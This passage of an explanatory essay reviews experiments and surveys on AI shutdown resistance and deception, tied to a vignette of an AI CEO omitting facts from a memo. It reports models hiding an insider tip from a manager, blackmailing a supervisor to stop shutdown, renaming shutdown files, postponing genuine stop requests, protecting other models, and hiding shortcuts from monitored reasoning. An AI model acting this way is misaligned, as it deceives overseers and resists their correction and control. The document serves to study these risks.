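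The earlier release of 11 transcripts had already drawn responses on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* inferred that many AI researchers knew the risk arguments well and that the safety community was too insular. Gates replied that most people in the larger sample had not heard of alignment. Another reader suggested that the CEO example "should gain more prominence" as a way to introduce people who know about AI to the risks. The story gives an engineer something definite to argue with, but Gates did not compare it with any other story, and the alignment question, which used the same CEO AI without the memo, also persuaded 55 people. To find out whether the memo is more persuasive than Russell's coffee robot, someone would have to tell each story to a different group of researchers and ask both groups the same question.

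## What later experiments and surveys show about the disputed points

In 2022, Gates had no real system to cite for interviewees who wanted an example. Experimenters have since produced several examples, though none reproduces the whole memo story. AI models have hidden facts from a supervisor and have acted to avoid shutdown, but mostly in separate experiments.

### Deceiving and threatening a supervisor

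The first close match came in 2023 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It set up GPT-4 as a trading agent at an imaginary firm. The agent received an insider tip about a coming merger, which the firm's management would not have wanted it to use, and traded on it anyway. When it reported the trade to its manager, it left out the tip and gave a different reason.

Like the CEO AI writing its memo, the trading agent was under pressure to make money and left the most important fact out of a message to its supervisor. But the agent was covering up something it had already done, whereas the CEO AI wants approval for something it plans to do, and the agent also gave a false explanation. The researchers built the temptation into the scenario, so the test doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have behaved this way in ordinary work. It does show that a language model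 can hide an important fact from its supervisor without being told to.

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested models that worked in simulated companies and faced replacement. In its most famous result, recounted in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

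Claude's blackmail had the same purpose as the memo, which was to change an overseer's decision before it took effect. Blackmail is a much cruder method because the threat alerts the supervisor that something has gone wrong, while readers of a memo that omits information never find out. The emails also put the affair and the shutdown conveniently close together, and Thorstad notes that the researchers who run such tests accept that the evidence is very limited.

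### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment. They gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

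Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. He finds it more surprising that telling the models to allow shutdown did not always work. That instruction cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% once they told the model that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

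A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---:|
| Finish the problems (no advance mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
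| Complying with shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Finish the problems first, then shut down | 100% |

The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early or save them, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. But even after the advance warning, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

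Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the behaviour comes from ambiguous instructions and is poor evidence of a drive to survive, although the model could still have a mild preference for survival. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. In its version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own.

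### Self-preservation or an unfinished task

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Palisade's researchers have not claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they also think the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task. It is harder to say how much that explanation should reassure anyone.

Under the Google DeepMind post, one commenter distinguished two things that people call self-preservation. A model may resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task, or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself, whatever its task. The commenter thought that the first, combined with a habit of following instructions, fully explained the results. Another commenter replied that people had been worrying about the first all along. A model with no lasting wish to survive could still work out in each new task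 that shutdown would get in the way, and it would then behave much like a model that had such a wish.

The two commenters disagreed mainly about control. The first thought the worst outcomes were fairly easy to avoid if a model takes its goals from its instructions, because users can add an instruction that allowing shutdown always takes priority. The second expected such instructions to prevent only the behaviour they specified, and thought models would reason more about how to achieve their goals as developers trained them on longer tasks.

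The shutdown vignette requires only that an AI resist shutdown to complete its task, since the CEO AI trims its memo for the sake of profit. The finding that models resist shutdown in order to finish their work therefore brings the tests closer to Gates's story, though it may sound like a debunking. One important difference is that every model Google DeepMind tested shut down without trouble once it had finished its mathematics problems, while a chief executive told to maximize profit has a task with no end.

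The same results support the interviewees who thought that good design would solve the problem, since adding a sentence or two of instruction removed the resistance in most models. But that instruction was about obeying shutdown orders and didn't cover what to put in a memo. The CEO AI could obey every shutdown order while writing memos that made such orders less likely. It would need a further instruction about keeping its overseers informed, which is harder to write precisely, and none of these experiments tested one.

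Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer a risk of existential catastrophe from Palisade's results: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions helped. The first matters little for the memo, which describes an ordinary business plan, but the other three are good reasons for caution about the memo too.

### Newer models

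The models in those experiments are now old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2026 on recordings of software work. They cut each recording off, inserted a request to stop, and noted what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. With seven models, 150 recordings, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points, there were 63,000 tests.

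Failures to comply were rare. The rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. Most of the failures came from three models with downloadable weights, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request inside a file or query result that the model would read. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

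| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

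The last two columns make the middle one hard to interpret. Anthropic's Fable 5 carried on after 23% of the requests it could not check, but it also wrongly stopped for only one of the 32 fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, even when the request was a line in a data file. An AI chief executive that did the same could be shut down by anyone able to put a request in a file it reads. Grok 4.6 did far better here than Grok 4 did in Palisade's test, but the tests are too different to show that xAI fixed the problem.

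Suspicion of the request explains only some of the failures. On the recordings of real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. The models mostly gave reasons related to their work. In about a quarter of the failures on those recordings, the model put its task first, and in another 8% it said that it had nearly finished. Kimi, for example, confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Some failures were trivial. In 18.5% of them, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones, and in about half of the failures on SWE-bench the models gave no reason.

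These results fit the view that models resist shutdown for the sake of a task. But they reveal very little about the memo, because Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model does once a request has arrived. The researchers point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant, so the CEO AI could get a perfect score. They suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when the request comes, which is the kind of test needed to study the vignette's scenario. They also tested only goals that the models received in their instructions, not goals that training might have instilled by mistake.

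In a 2026 University of California study, models acted to preserve other models, which is harder to explain by unfinished tasks. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying human protectiveness, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (Fortune, 2026). These are guesses, but the behaviour matters for one of the remedies that interviewees proposed, in which a second AI reads the CEO AI's records and lists what the memo left out. The second AI must be willing to report facts that would get the first one shut down.

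### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Interviewees who expected designers to remove the incentive could point to training, in which developers can penalize bad behaviour until it becomes rare. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where such a penalty had an unwanted effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one training run, developers penalized shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, and accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning too.

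The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

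A developer who had read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Penalizing only the omissions that overseers discover has this weakness, and Google's run shows that it can occur in real training. But the run was small and wasn't used in any released model, and Google could avoid the mistake by not applying the penalty to the reasoning. The run therefore shows that a designer can easily get the penalty wrong, but not that the mistake is unavoidable.

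The model's silence also differs from the CEO AI's because the model had no overseer to persuade and no shutdown to avoid. The figures give no evidence that it planned to hide anything. Training had favoured reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, so the model produced more of it. A system scored on human approval, as in the shorter version of Gates's story, might learn in the same way to write misleading memos that leave out unwelcome facts, without thinking about being shut down.

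Oversight of current models is useful but incomplete. Biyani and colleagues found, for instance, that watching only for explicit refusals would miss most of the cases where models failed to stop on the two benchmarks.

### What researchers think

Gates's interviews also supplied the questions for a later survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned the top nine into statements for people to rate. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that Field also attended.

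Two of the statements are close to the instrumental question. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. On a five-point scale, safety researchers and academics gave the first statement similar average ratings (3.7 and 3.4) but differed much more on the second (1.3 and 2.9). With so few safety researchers, this is only suggestive, but it fits the two parts of Gates's question, the incentive and the danger.

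The word "spontaneously" is unfortunate. Someone who accepted the memo argument might reject the statement, because the argument doesn't need any drive to emerge.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. According to the paper's summary, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that we can always turn AIs off (correlation −0.30). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, though people who were already worried also had more reason to read it.

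Field randomly gave each person one of four short articles, including one by Stuart Russell, and found no clear effect on their opinions. About half of Gates's interviewees, however, reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. A long conversation may be more persuasive than an article, but the two studies also measured change differently. Gates asked people whether their beliefs had changed, while Field asked the same questions before and after the reading.

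Most of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's summary, 77% in its detailed results). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. It asked a different question, about the one thing that most worried each person about AI, so its lower figures do not necessarily contradict Field's. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Overall, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or equalled the risks.

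The two findings are compatible, because a person can think that researchers ought to be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about fraud or fake news, just as some of Gates's interviewees put nuclear war ahead of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 5% of people who thought general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of others. Similarly, Gates's interviewees who expected general AI were more willing to accept the argument about shutdown.

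The difference between Field's 51% and the 60% whom Shermohammed counted as accepting the instrumental argument in 2022 does not show that researchers have become more sceptical. Gates told people a story and argued with them, and anyone who agreed at some point was counted, whereas Field's respondents rated a one-line statement on their own. Field also deliberately included safety researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a wider group, including people who apply AI in other sciences, and asked nothing about shutdown. Measuring a change would require putting the same question to similar samples in different years.

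Both surveys ended before Anthropic's blackmail study and Palisade's shutdown tests came out, so they cannot show whether researchers who wanted an example in 2022 would find these convincing. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their answers in June and July 2024, and Field's paper dates from January 2025.
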